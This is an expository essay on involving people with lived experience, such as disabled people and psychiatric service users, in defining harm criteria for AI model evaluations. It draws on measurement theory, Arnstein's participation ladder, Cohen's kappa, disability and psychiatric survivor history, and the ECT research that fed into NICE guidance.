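# Involving people with lived experience in defining evaluation criteria for AI model harms

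## What does it mean for affected people to define harm in an AI evaluation?

Companies and outside researchers test AI language models for harmful behaviour by sending them prompts and counting the harmful responses. The count depends on a harm criterion, a stated rule for deciding whether a response is harmful. Researchers and company staff write most of these rules. Some evaluation teams now share the job with people who have lived experience, meaning knowledge of a condition, identity or treatment that comes from living with it rather than from training. The practice borrows from disability politics and health research, where people have argued for decades over who gets to define a problem.

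*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft test of disability-related harms, includes a case in which a blind person asks a chatbot how to fry an egg. The chatbot suggests touching the hot pan to check whether the egg is ready. The person could burn a hand, but a rater working through a general safety checklist would pass the response because it contains no slur, no threat and nothing illegal.

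Blind cooks may draw finer distinctions about which cooking advice is harmful than a sighted reader expects. *A Contextual Inquiry of People with Vision Impairments in Cooking* (2024) describes one participant who touches the side of a wok to judge its heat, and another who drops a little egg yolk into the oil and listens. Participants in *Non-Visual Cooking* (2021) worried about burning themselves on a hot pan, and one explained that feeling whether food is done takes very slow, gentle movements. A rule against ever telling blind users to touch cookware would therefore rule out a technique that some blind cooks rely on, while having no rule would allow advice that could cause burns. People who cook this way are well placed to say when such advice becomes harmful.

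### How a harm evaluation gets built

Political scientists had the same difficulty with words like "democracy" long before AI researchers did. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) separate four levels, from a vague idea to a number. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematized concept is the one formulation that a particular group of researchers adopts, usually with an explicit definition. The third level is the indicators, or scoring procedures, and the fourth is the scores themselves. Researchers have almost nothing to choose when they systematize a concept like "triangle", but a lot when the concept is contested, and Adcock and Collier warn them against pretending that the word itself settles the choice.

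*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applied this scheme to AI. Its running example is text that demeans social groups. A team first picks the groups and a definition, then ties the definition to things a reader can observe in a text, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The team also decides how to combine those observations, in this case by adding up the occurrences. These steps are called systematization and are done on paper. Next the team builds an instrument, such as a set of annotators with written guidelines or an automatic classifier, and applies it to a sample of model outputs. Alongside these steps, in a process called interrogation, people check whether the definition and the scores can be trusted, and send the team back to an earlier step if they can't.

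Affected people can enter at any of these points, though what they can change there differs a good deal.

| Stage | What the team settles | What an affected person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Systematization | Which meanings of "harm" the test covers, and the exact definition | Propose, redraw or reject a definition, for example "advice that would injure this user, given the disability the user mentioned" |
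| Operationalization | The rubric (the written list of criteria), the choice of raters, the rule for combining ratings | Find wording that fails in real situations; object to the choice of raters |
| Application | Which responses to test, and a label for each | Label responses under the finished rule |
| Interrogation | Whether the scores mean what the team takes them to mean | Name harms that the definition leaves out, or damage that the test itself may do |

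Most participation happens in the third row. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, note that participants typically arrive at the end of the process, to judge the quality of outputs. Suppose, in the egg example, that the definition of harm they are given covers only insults, threats and help with crime. A blind annotator who follows that rubric will mark the cooking advice safe. If the annotator marks it harmful instead, the team will probably treat the label as a mistake. Hiring ten more blind annotators would not fix the definition, because none of them has the job of changing it.

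Wallach and colleagues distinguish conceptual debates, about whether a definition is right, from operational debates, about whether the instrument captures that definition. People with no technical training can join a conceptual debate if somebody has written the definition down, but often nobody has. Wallach and colleagues argue that two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, go directly from a loose description of a stereotype to an instrument, so the crowdworkers who supplied the data had to rely on their own ideas, for instance about whether a true generalization about a group is a stereotype.

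This gap also troubles people who run evaluations. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners whose work includes measuring how AI systems demean or ignore social groups. All 12 had chosen not to use publicly available instruments because these did not fit their situation closely enough, and seven complained that the concepts lacked a clear definition or any link to existing theory. Few people answered the call for interviews, and the paper does not estimate how common the complaint is. Still, the complaint suggests that writing down the definition would be useful even to a team with no interest in participation.

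Work on the definition can also bring up harms that raters would miss by labelling responses one at a time. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) describes six two-hour workshops in which 23 people in New York tested an existing definition of "erasure", roughly speech that disempowers a group by denying its existence, its distinctness or its particular needs. Participants wrote their own definitions and examples, sorted sample sentences into erasure, other harm and no harm, and then saw the researchers' definition, which they largely agreed with. One scenario involved a system that kept producing heterosexual couples whenever a user requested a love story, and a participant argued that it would be erasure if this still happened after a hundred prompts. A rater who sees one story at a time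 cannot record this problem, because each story is harmless on its own and the harm is in the repetition. The workshops are weaker evidence about lived experience, because the researchers recruited adults familiar with online media or AI and did not require them to belong to any particular group.

### Domain experts and experiential experts

Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, distinguish two kinds of experts an evaluation may need. Domain experts, such as data scientists, lawyers and historians, have training or a profession. Experiential experts are living the experience in question or are close to someone who is. Neither group outranks the other, but each is poorly suited to the other's job. Kahn and Kohli compare this to designing an airplane, where structural engineers should decide how strong the wings must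 be and passengers should decide what counts as a comfortable seat.

One example comes from rural Togo, where the government used mobile-phone records and machine learning to choose who would receive cash payments during the Covid-19 pandemic. Privacy specialists worried about surveillance, consent and whether someone could re-identify people in the data, while villagers worried about what would happen if a spouse, the household or the neighbours saw their phone records. A privacy test written by the specialists alone would have left out the harm villagers talked about most.

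In the first round of interviews for the Togo work, researchers asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data. Many responded with blank stares because they knew little about what such data contained. The researchers then used pictures and stories to explain what the data contained, and asked how villagers would feel if particular people saw their records. This drew plenty of answers. An evaluation team could easily repeat the initial mistake, for example by asking disabled people to comment on a scoring formula, and then conclude from their silence that they had nothing to add.

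Lived experience is also specific to particular situations. *Who should I involve in my research and why?*, a guide to public involvement in health research, advises choosing the people whose experience bears most closely on the question, who may be patients, carers, members of the public or health professionals. A blind person who never cooks might have little to say about the egg. Some people have both lived and professional expertise, such as a blind accessibility engineer. People have long disagreed about how far anyone's experience gives them authority to speak for others.

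One small comparison suggests that a language model can't reliably supply either sort of expertise. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write criteria for judging pictures of a braille notetaker, an electronic device on which blind people write and read notes by touch. One criterion required a display for visual feedback, so a rater who applied the rubric carefully would have marked correct pictures wrong. For other objects, such as a traditional saree from Kerala, the model's criteria overlapped substantially with the community's, so the failure seems to depend on how much the model has already learned about the object.

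### From consultation to control

Affected people can be included in discussions about how to define harm without having power over the definition. The usual scale for measuring that power predates this research and comes from Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein looked at American urban renewal and anti-poverty programs that claimed to involve poor residents, and ranked eight kinds of involvement by how much power the residents held.

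She did not count the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, as participation, because officials used them to win residents' support or to "cure" residents. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because residents may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents gain real power at partnership, where they can negotiate, and more at delegated power and citizen control, where they hold most of the seats or run the program outright.

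Arnstein's example of how consultation goes wrong applies closely to labelling. Survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted play areas for small children. But most of the women had answered without knowing what else they could have, and Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked play areas lower if someone had mentioned free health insurance. Similarly, a person who may answer only "harmful" or "safe" answers sincerely, but from options that somebody else chose.

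On this scale, annotators who label outputs under someone else's rubric reach consultation at best. An advisory panel whose recommendations a company may ignore is placation. The disabled contributors to *DisaBench* had what Kim and colleagues describe as an effective veto over which categories of harm were included, which is closer to partnership. The New York workshops took place at the definition stage but still stayed low on the ladder. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give participants full authority over the definition. They defend this by arguing that intensive participation at every step does not scale, whereas a definition that people have examined once can be built into an automated test and used for many models. That is a fair argument for concentrating participation early, but it does little to settle who should have the final say at that stage.

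Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was simplified. She thought a realistic one might have 150 rungs, and she stressed that views differ among the powerful and among the powerless.

The two reasons to involve affected people are that they know things others miss and that they have a right to a say in decisions about harm to themselves. The first reason applies only if their involvement improves the test, but they have that right even if the test comes out the same.

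*How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (Matias and Price, 2025) argues for public involvement on scientific grounds. Price, who directs the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), gives an example in HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025). Chicago's police department used to publish summaries of complaints against officers while withholding the complaints themselves. After a court forced the release of the texts in 2020, hundreds of volunteers read and sorted them by hand. They classed some incidents as sexual assault or rape that the police summaries had described as something more routine, such as an improper search. A machine learning model then learned the volunteers' categories and sorted the remaining complaints by them. The categories changed when different people did the sorting, although the volunteers had not necessarily suffered this treatment themselves,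 and the account comes from an organization that took part.

### Ground truth and agreement

Ground truth is the set of labels that a team treats as correct when it scores a model, a classifier or an automated judge. Wallach and colleagues point out that for a concept like harm, no directly observable and universally accepted labels exist. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media comments, uses as its "gold standard" the ratings that two annotators gave after discussing their differences. This is ordinary practice, and it means that the labels depend on who the two annotators were.

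Teams therefore report how often raters agreed before any such discussion. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people labelling at random will match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the common correction for two raters, removes that part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Under the definition in *Beyond kappa*, a paper on agreement in diagnosis, chance agreement is the product of the two raters' rates of answering "harmful" plus the product of their rates of answering "safe". Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts.

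Two invented cases of 100 responses each show how the number behaves.

| | Both say harmful | Both say safe | Only rater A says harmful | Only rater B says harmful | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is common | 20 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 70% | 54.5% | 0.34 |
| Harm is rare | 2 | 90 | 4 | 4 | 92% | 88.7% | 0.29 |

In the first case, each rater calls 35 responses harmful and 65 safe, so chance agreement is 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.545, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.34. In the second, each rater calls only 6 harmful, so chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Kappa is lower in the second case even though raw agreement is 22 points higher. When nearly every response is safe, two raters who say "safe" out of habit will agree almost every time, so raw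 agreement can't be much higher than chance agreement.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and the effect can be much larger. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. When 52 of the agreements were "yes" and one was "no", kappa was 0.18. When the 53 agreements were split 27 and 26 instead, kappa was 0.77. In parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things*, kappa was zero because one annotator had given every item the same label, which makes chance agreement equal to observed agreement and the numerator of kappa zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of language models used as raters, notes that lopsided labels are common in safety tests and therefore reports raw agreement alongside kappa.

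A low kappa can reflect real disagreement about harm rather than an artefact. In the rare-harm case, 10 responses were flagged by at least one rater, and both raters flagged 2 of them. In the common-harm case, both flagged 20 out of 50. The raters therefore agreed less about harm in the rare-harm case, and their 92% agreement there comes almost entirely from responses that neither flagged. Anyone comparing kappa across kinds of harm needs to know how often each kind occurred, and preferably the four underlying counts.

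Kappa measures agreement between raters, so even a perfect score does not test their definition of harm. Adcock and Collier distinguish random error, which makes repeated measurements inconsistent, from systematic error, which occurs when scores do not match the concept they are meant to measure. Kappa can detect only inconsistency. Two sighted raters using the same checklist of insults, threats and crimes could agree on every response in a test, including the one about the egg. If a blind cook who objects to the hot pan replaced one of them, kappa would fall.

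## How did the disability and psychiatric survivor movements win a say over what counts as harm?

If an evaluation team's raters stop agreeing once a blind cook joins them, the team can treat the cook as a source of error or reconsider its definition of harm. Disabled people in Britain spent the 1970s pressing for the second option, against doctors, charities and welfare experts who had defined their problems for them. In 1972 the *Guardian* printed a letter from Paul Hunt, a disabled man who wanted a new organization controlled by disabled people. The letter led to the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), as Baldwinson recounts in *UPIAS* (2019).

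### Disability as something society does

UPIAS opposed what is now usually called the medical model, which attributes a disabled person's difficulties to their body. On this view, someone can't get to work because she can't walk, so she needs treatment or, failing that, care and a pension. Doctors are therefore the natural judges of what is wrong and how bad it is.

*Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976), the record of a November 1975 meeting between UPIAS and the Disability Alliance, sets out UPIAS's distinction between impairment and disability. UPIAS defined impairment as a missing or defective limb, organ or mechanism of the body, and disability as the disadvantage that people with impairments face because society takes little or no account of them and so excludes them from ordinary activities. Activists later called this view the social model. UPIAS gave the example of people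 who wear glasses, who have impaired sight but are probably no poorer than anyone else, whereas the same society shuts out people who are blind or use wheelchairs.

In Adcock and Collier's terms, the Union had replaced one systematized concept with another, which changes what a researcher would count. A survey based on the medical model might record how far each person can walk, while one based on the social model might record how many local buses, schools and workplaces each person can't use. The Union complained that the Alliance's approach led to ever finer assessments of what individuals could do, and drew attention away from how society excluded them. Similarly, if a blind cook were burned following the chatbot's egg advice, the cause under the medical model would be blindness, and under the social model it would be a product whose makers took no account of blind cooks.

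The Union's definition covered only physical impairment, and accessible buses don't relieve pain caused by the impairment itself. The Alliance's speakers also doubted that anyone could separate cause from effect so neatly. They were campaigning for a state income for disabled people and saw nothing wrong with tackling poverty first. The Union wanted financial help too, but it thought poverty was a symptom of exclusion, above all from employment. It feared that benefits on their own would be used to justify keeping disabled people out of work.

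The two groups also argued about who should do the defining. About 30 experts had worked out the Alliance's detailed income proposals before the Alliance had a constitution or had made sure that disabled people were involved. When the Union's speakers objected, Peter Townsend, the sociologist who led for the Alliance, said the experts were there to "give dignity to an exchange of correspondence with the Prime Minister". Vic Finkelstein of the Union argued that groups of experts entrench disabled people's disability by speaking for them. The Union concluded that disabled people had to become their own experts.

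Townsend had serious arguments for the Alliance. As a federation of many organizations, it could stop the government from playing one group off against another, and disabled people ran some of its member organizations. Charles Taylor of the National Federation of the Blind called his group an "organisation of blind people and not for blind people", and said that joining the Alliance had not weakened its internal democracy. Before the meeting, both sides had agreed in writing that disabled people should take control of their own lives with the advice and help of others, and that professionals should be committed to promoting that control. They disagreed about whether a federation that began with a panel of experts could live up to that agreement.

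### From a slogan to a treaty obligation

Disability activists used the motto "nothing about us without us" to demand a say in decisions about their lives. Their organizations brought this demand into international law by helping negotiate the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006. Article 4(3) obliges governments to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, including children, through their representative organizations in decisions that concern them.

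The treaty's wording is loose enough that a government could hold one meeting with a friendly charity and say it had consulted. In *General comment No. 7*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2018) tried to close such gaps. The Committee consists of the experts who monitor the treaty, and its general comments are influential interpretations, though governments don't always follow them.

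The Committee expects consultation to begin early, before a government approves a law or policy. Authorities should give "due weight" to the views of disabled people's organizations and afterwards explain how they used them. The obligation covers general laws and budgets as well as disability policy, whenever these might affect disabled people. An authority that wants to skip consultation has to prove that its measure would not affect disabled people disproportionately. The Committee warns against consultation as a formality, and says the obligation includes research, partnerships, and "delegated power and citizen control", which are the top two rungs of Arnstein's ladder.

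The Committee also took up Taylor's distinction between "of" and "for". To count as an organization of disabled people, a body must meet two main conditions:

- disabled people lead, direct and govern it;
- disabled people make up a clear majority of its members.

An organization of disabled people should also exist mainly to pursue their rights, and be independent of public authorities. A charity that runs services for blind people and has mostly sighted trustees would not qualify. The Committee sees a conflict of interest, because an organization that provides services may put its own purposes ahead of the rights of the people who use them. ENIL, a European network that campaigns for independent living, considers the comment significant partly because it settles which organizations may call themselves organizations of disabled people.

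As an exception to the test, organizations of relatives can take part when people with intellectual disabilities or dementia, or disabled children, want their families' support. The relatives' role is then to help the disabled person speak and take control. Umbrella bodies may speak only for their member organizations, not for individuals, and only on matters the members have decided together. A government that applies the test strictly will therefore still have to choose whom to invite, and the Committee says disabled people should decide for themselves which organizations represent them.

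Article 4(3) binds states, so it gives disabled people no direct claim on a company that writes a safety rubric for its own chatbot. The company could still adopt the Committee's test voluntarily when it chooses partners.

### Psychiatric survivors and their alternatives

Former psychiatric patients could use only part of the Union's argument, because the Union had written about physical impairment, while many of them thought the harm came from the treatment itself and the power to impose it. Doctors could also dismiss their objections as symptoms, a problem wheelchair users did not usually have.

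Former patients in the United States began to organize around 1970, with the Insane Liberation Front in Portland, Oregon. Groups in New York, Boston and San Francisco followed within two years. About fifty people met in Detroit in 1973 for the movement's first conference. A sympathetic psychology professor had proposed calling it "The Rights of the Mentally Disabled", but the former patients rejected the title as stigmatizing. From 1976 they closed the annual conference to everyone except patients and ex-patients. They had found that in mixed groups the few professionals tended to become leaders, and the group's aims shrank to modest reform. Meeting alone also let them compare experiences and notice a pattern in what doctors had presented as private problems.

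In *On Our Own* (1978), Judi Chamberlin, a former patient, argued for going further and creating alternatives to the mental health system that former patients ran themselves. One model was the Mental Patients' Association in Vancouver, which opened a drop-in centre and residences within months of its founding in 1971. American groups did not start such projects until the late 1970s, largely because they lacked money. Their members could still use professional services, but people who ran their own service had less need to persuade a psychiatrist that the old service had hurt them.

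Seven patients at Boston State Hospital sued in 1975, and their case established a limited right to refuse psychiatric drugs in Massachusetts. Courts in New York and California later recognized similar rights. But each state kept a procedure for overriding a refusal, so patients could object without having the final say. By the late 1980s, most patients who refused drugs and got a hearing still had to take them.

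### Better psychiatry or none

The psychiatric survivor movement never agreed on whether psychiatry could be reformed. In *The Movement*, Starkman (1981) described new groups across the Western world trying to decide whether they could reform "the system" or had to build an alternative community. By 1985 American activists had formed rival national organizations. The one that became the National Association of Psychiatric Survivors wanted to end all involuntary treatment. The National Mental Health Consumers' Association was more willing to work with the mental health system.

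Activists also disagreed about what to call themselves. According to *Patient Advocacy and Liberation*, a library exhibit on the period, people who called themselves "ex-patients" or "survivors" tended to reject forced treatment and the idea that their distress was medical, while "consumer" signalled a willingness to collaborate. Survivors objected to "consumer" because it suggested a customer's freedom to walk away, which a person under a commitment order doesn't have. "Service user", the usual British term, is more neutral.

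When the newsletter *Dendron* (1988) invited activists to debate unity, the first question on its list was whether commitment or forced drugging can ever be justified. The editors said it was one of the questions that had split national organizations. More information about the effects of treatment would not necessarily have settled it, because people could agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether it involved harm. Suppose that staff inject a man against his will and he recovers. A survivor who believes that force violates the man's liberty will count the injection as a harm despite his recovery. A consumer who wants better psychiatry might instead ask whether the drug was necessary and whether it helped.

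Activists from both sides kept looking for common ground. *The First National Summit of Mental Health Consumers and Survivors* describes a later meeting that had a separate working group on "force and coercion." But most people who had received psychiatric treatment belonged to none of these organizations, and many had probably never heard of them.

### Patients as researchers

In Britain, service users also moved into research. The Service User Research Enterprise (SURE), at the Institute of Psychiatry in London, began around 2001 and soon employed five researchers who had experienced distress or used mental health services. SURE later produced VOICE, a measure of inpatient care that service users helped create. One of SURE's first large projects was on electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors anaesthetize a patient and pass an electric current through the head to cause a seizure,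 mostly to treat severe depression. About 11,000 people a year received it in England at the time.

The Department of Health commissioned SURE to review what patients thought of ECT, alongside a separate analysis of clinical trials. Diana Rose, Til Wykes and their colleagues published the main results in the *BMJ* as *Patients' perspectives on electroconvulsive therapy* (2003). Two members of the team, Rose and Pete Fleischmann, had received ECT, and a third, Jonathan Bindman, had administered it.

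The team reviewed existing studies, 26 by clinicians and nine that patients had led or helped to carry out. Sixteen of the 35 dealt with whether patients felt they had benefited, and seven met the team's criteria for investigating memory loss. The rates of perceived benefit varied too widely for a single average to mean much. But patient-led studies found lower rates than clinician-led ones, according to Science Blog's *Many patients are not satisfied with electroconvulsive therapy* (2003).

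Reports of persistent memory loss did not follow this pattern. The rates were relatively high in both kinds of study, ranging from 29% to 55% of patients. The review's headline figure was "at least one third", which is a fair summary, although the lowest rate was slightly below that. The Royal College of Psychiatrists was then telling patients that over 80% of recipients were satisfied and that memory loss was not clinically important. Rose's team concluded that this statement was unfounded.

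The obvious explanation for the gap in benefit is that unhappy patients are more likely to join patient-led surveys. The two researchers who had received ECT also suspected that the way patients were questioned affected their answers. In the studies with the highest satisfaction, the treating doctor had often asked a few simple questions during the course of treatment or as soon as it ended. From their own time in hospital, the researchers thought patients in this position might say they felt better to avoid more treatment, or simply to make the doctor go away. Waite (2013), in *Patients' and carers' perspectives on ECT*, a chapter in the Royal College's own handbook, accepts the basic pattern: clinicians asked fewer and simpler questions, asked them sooner, and got more favourable answers when the treating doctor asked them in hospital.

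In a later survey, the same research group changed the conditions by posting a patient-designed questionnaire of 20 items to the homes of 108 people six weeks after a course of ECT. About 41% returned it. Of the 43 who answered a question about having ECT again, 19 said they would, seven said they possibly would and 17 said they never would. Waite adds that among the 19 people who had just had their first course, only four would definitely repeat it.

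The Royal College has since asked patients "Did ECT help you?", and 77% answered yes. A person may feel helped and still refuse a second course, so the two results are compatible. But *A Survey of 1144 ECT Recipients, Family Members and Friends* points out that the College gave respondents no way to answer that ECT had made things worse. The same paper reviews early trials that compared ECT with a placebo procedure. In four of them, psychiatrists' ratings showed more improvement after real ECT. Three of those four trials also asked patients to rate the effect. Two found no difference in the patients' ratings, and the third never reported them. The trials are old and few, but the patients and psychiatrists in them were rating the same treatment, so a difference in who took part can't explain the gap.

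The patient-led and clinician-led studies in the *BMJ* review differed in who asked the questions, when, where and in how much detail, and in who answered them. Some patient-led reports drew on members of campaigning groups such as ECT Anonymous, who already had reasons to be critical. The review therefore can't show how much of the gap in reported benefit would remain if service users and doctors put the same questions, at the same time, to the same sort of patient. It also can't show that patients gave different answers because the researchers had received ECT. It is better evidence that such researchers interpret answers differently, because their own experience led them to an explanation of the high satisfaction rates that the clinicians' reports had not dealt with.

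The memory finding is better supported because clinicians' own studies found similar rates, so it is hard to attribute to the recruitment of unhappy patients. But it still relies on self-reports. Clinicians point out that poor attention or slowed thinking can feel like memory loss, and that neuropsychological testing is needed to tell them apart.

Other reviews are more favourable. *Electroconvulsive therapy* (2010), which covers 75 reports, describes recipients as more positive about the treatment than the general public is. Griffiths and O'Neill-Kerr (2019), in *Patients', Carers', and the Public's Perspectives on Electroconvulsive Therapy*, found that most recipients and their carers report positive views, and that many patients report no memory loss. These findings are compatible with a third of patients having lasting memory problems, since most patients can be satisfied even if the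 treatment harms a large minority.

### The same figures, read two ways

Two years later the team published a companion review about consent, *Information, consent and perceived coercion* (Rose, Wykes and colleagues, 2005). It used 13 clinical studies, four reports by or with patients, and 134 first-hand accounts from websites, newspapers, patient newsletters and an oral history archive. This time the clinical studies and the reports by or with patients mostly agreed on the numbers.

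| What patients reported | Clinician-led studies | Studies led by or made with patients |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information about ECT beforehand | About half said yes in seven of eight studies | About half in two of four studies, far fewer in the other two |
| Enough information about side effects | Higher in both studies that asked | Lower in both studies that asked |
| Signed a consent form but felt they had no free choice | About a third overall, with no clear split between the two kinds of study | About a third overall, though one detailed survey found more |

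In four British studies, clinicians had also tested what patients knew about ECT. They counted as informed any patient who knew that it involves an anaesthetic, an electric current through the head and a convulsion. Between 7% and 16% of patients knew all three. When asked about the convulsion, some said that the doctor wouldn't allow such a thing.

The researchers drew different conclusions from these figures. One clinician, writing in 1988, suggested that doctors should perhaps not force information on patients who don't want it. Most clinical researchers considered trust in the doctor welcome, or at least a legitimate choice. The mental health charity Mind found similar proportions and called the situation unacceptable. Rose and colleagues agreed with Mind. Several first-hand accounts in their review don't describe trust. One woman remembered signing the form at night, heavily drugged,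 after taking all her medication. Another recalled a doctor telling her he would detain her under the Mental Health Act if she refused.

This disagreement resembles the one between raters in an AI evaluation, except that nobody disputes the count. The two groups of researchers applied different standards for consent, so they disagreed about whether it is a failure if half of patients lack adequate information. Asking more patients would give a more precise percentage but wouldn't settle which standard is right.

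Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys did not all ask the same question, that few included people treated under legal compulsion, and that people who post about ECT online aren't typical recipients. ECT also affects short-term memory, so some patients may have forgotten what staff told them. The researchers doubt that forgetting explains all the cases, because so many patients felt uninformed.

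Recipients still complain about the information they are given. Read, Hancock and colleagues surveyed 858 recipients in an online study covering 44 countries, and 60% said they had not received adequate information. This was a convenience sample of people who found the survey and chose to answer, so the percentage can't be generalized to all recipients.

### What changed in the guidance

While Rose's team was still working on the first review, the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England and Wales, was deciding when doctors should use ECT. Its committee considered 119 randomized trials. It also used the team's report on patients' accounts and took submissions from eight patient and carer groups, including ECT Anonymous and Mind. NICE's *Sources of evidence considered by the Committee* lists Fleischmann among the individual experts the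 committee consulted.

The committee accepted that ECT worked better than a sham procedure in the short term. But it concluded in NICE's *Evidence and interpretation* that no trial had adequately captured users' views or quality of life, and that the scales used in the trials did not capture the nature and extent of patients' cognitive problems. Limited trial evidence suggested that these problems might fade within six months, while patients' accounts suggested they could last much longer or be permanent. The committee took "special note" of users' experiences and wrote that these featured significantly in its decision to restrict ECT.

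Patients had therefore given the committee reason to doubt the trials' scales, which could fail to measure what patients meant when they complained that ECT had damaged their memory.

NICE's *Guidance on the use of electroconvulsive therapy* recommended ECT only for rapid, short-term relief of severe symptoms, after other treatments had failed or when the condition might be life-threatening. The recommendation covered severe depression, catatonia and severe or prolonged mania, but not schizophrenia, for which the trial evidence was inconclusive. The committee also insisted that staff never obtain consent by threatening patients with compulsory treatment.

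This was a much bigger victory for people who wanted better psychiatry than for those who wanted ECT abolished. The committee had heard from patients who considered ECT lifesaving and from others who described terror and abuse, and it kept the treatment. In the terms of Arnstein's ladder, patients were consulted and had unusual influence, but the committee made the decision. In 2009 NICE broadened its advice so that doctors could also consider ECT for severe depression when a patient needed a rapid response. The Royal College, which had disagreed with NICE over the earlier guidance, welcomed the change. In 2025 NICE consulted on closing the old guidance and moving what remained of it into its guidelines on particular conditions.

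### Co-optation, and the reply from inside

Activists call it "co-optation" when an institution adopts a movement's language and recruits some of its people but keeps the power the movement was challenging. One example dates from the early twentieth century, when Clifford Beers, an American businessman, wrote a book attacking the abuse he had seen as a mental patient. He later founded a national reform organization, but he toned down his criticism of leading psychiatrists to win their support, and he backed away from his plan to recruit former patients.

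The turning point for the modern American movement came in 1985, when the National Institute of Mental Health, a federal agency, paid for a new national conference called Alternatives, which a group of ex-patients hosted in Baltimore. The movement's own unfunded conference met for the last time that summer. Opponents of the new arrangement complained that activists were dropping their shared declaration of principles and working with the American Psychiatric Association. They also saw fewer independent local groups and more groups that the mental health system had set up or supported. Groups that depend on the system for their budget have a reason to moderate their criticism of it.

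People who worked with the agencies give a different account. According to the Alternatives Conference's own history, NIMH's Community Support Program had become convinced that former patients had important ideas and skills to offer. The history also quotes a mental health official who credits their movement with the most important innovations in the field over two decades. The conference is unlikely to be neutral about its own influence, but some of the gains are specific. Ex-patients who attended the program's earlier meetings, where professionals vastly outnumbered them, got the program to acknowledge that patient-run services needed funding. They also met activists from other regions, which few of them could otherwise have afforded to do.

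The opponents have a good case that the agency held the power, since it chose to fund the conference and could also choose to stop. Their case is weaker if they mean that nothing changed, because the patient-run services that activists had wanted since the early 1970s did get public money. But the activists had also originally demanded an end to forced treatment, and the funding did nothing to end it.

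SURE met the same problem in research. Once funders began requiring user involvement, academics with nearly finished proposals would ask the unit to endorse them. SURE refused, and set up a weekly clinic where academics could get advice on involving service users in their studies. Its researchers still had less standing than their clinical colleagues, partly because illness and discrimination had interrupted their careers. Some research meetings reminded them of ward rounds. Local service users could also be suspicious of anyone who had taken a job at the Institute of Psychiatry.

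The unit also tried to keep service users from being isolated on the committee that set research priorities and allocated funds for the Institute and its partner health trust. Two service users joined the committee, and a group of 15 read the papers with them beforehand and decided which points to raise. In December 2002 the group held a conference where local service users chose their own priorities, many of which concerned social support more than medical treatment. The group then persuaded the committee to make psychosocial interventions its first research priority.

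## How does participatory research turn experience into a measure, and what changes?

Service users on a priorities committee can influence what researchers study, but whoever writes the questionnaire still decides what counts as a good result. In health research, that is usually a clinician or an academic. Researchers call these questionnaires "patient-reported outcome measures", but Rose (2018), in *Participatory research*, objects that patients answer the questions without having devised them. That puts patients in much the same position as annotators applying somebody else's rubric.

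### Who makes which decision

In community-based participatory research, members of the studied community share decisions with researchers, from choosing the question to interpreting the results. Barbara Israel and colleagues set out principles for the approach in a 1998 review for public health researchers. The principles are more concrete when restated as decisions that someone has to make. Rose asks who sets the research agenda, who runs and governs the work, and who interprets the information. A team writing a questionnaire also has to decide what the questions cover, which wording to keep, and what to do with a question that respondents value but that performs badly in statistical tests.

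*Community-Based Participatory Research to Adapt Health Measures* (Nicolaidis, Raymaker and colleagues, 2015) describes an American survey on violence and health among people with developmental disabilities, such as autism or intellectual disability, and includes a table of who did what. The funder had already set the broad research questions. Academic investigators proposed what to measure and looked for existing scales, and a steering committee that included four disabled community leaders narrowed the options. Two advisory boards, on which eight of the 12 members had developmental disabilities, decided what to measure, picked scales from the shortlist and recommended changes to the wording. The investigators then reconciled the boards' differences and finalized the text for testing.

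The project describes researchers and community members as equal partners, which is fair for some of these decisions but overstates the community members' role in others. Disabled people had the most influence over which scales to use and how to word them, and the least over the topic, so no single rung of Arnstein's ladder can describe a project like this.

### How former patients built VOICE

Researchers at SURE took on more of these decisions themselves when they built VOICE (Views on Inpatient Care), a questionnaire about psychiatric wards. According to Rose, 49 people who had been inpatients in the previous two years joined four focus groups, and each group met twice. *VOICE*, the original report (Evans, Rose and colleagues, 2012), gives the number at this stage as 37. The facilitators told the groups that they had used mental health services too, and one facilitator had experience of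 compulsory admission. The groups met away from hospital premises and talked freely, with much black humour. Even so, one participant said at the end of a session, "oh, I forgot you are not psychiatrists". Rose takes this to mean that the researchers had not made the relationship fully equal.

After the first meetings, the researchers looked for themes in the transcripts and began to draft questions. They took this analysis to the second meetings, and all but one person returned. The groups mostly agreed with the analysis and added things they had forgotten. The researchers, who were service users themselves, then decided what the material meant and wrote a draft questionnaire. Rose acknowledges that they drew on their own experience to do this, because themes don't simply "emerge" from a transcript.

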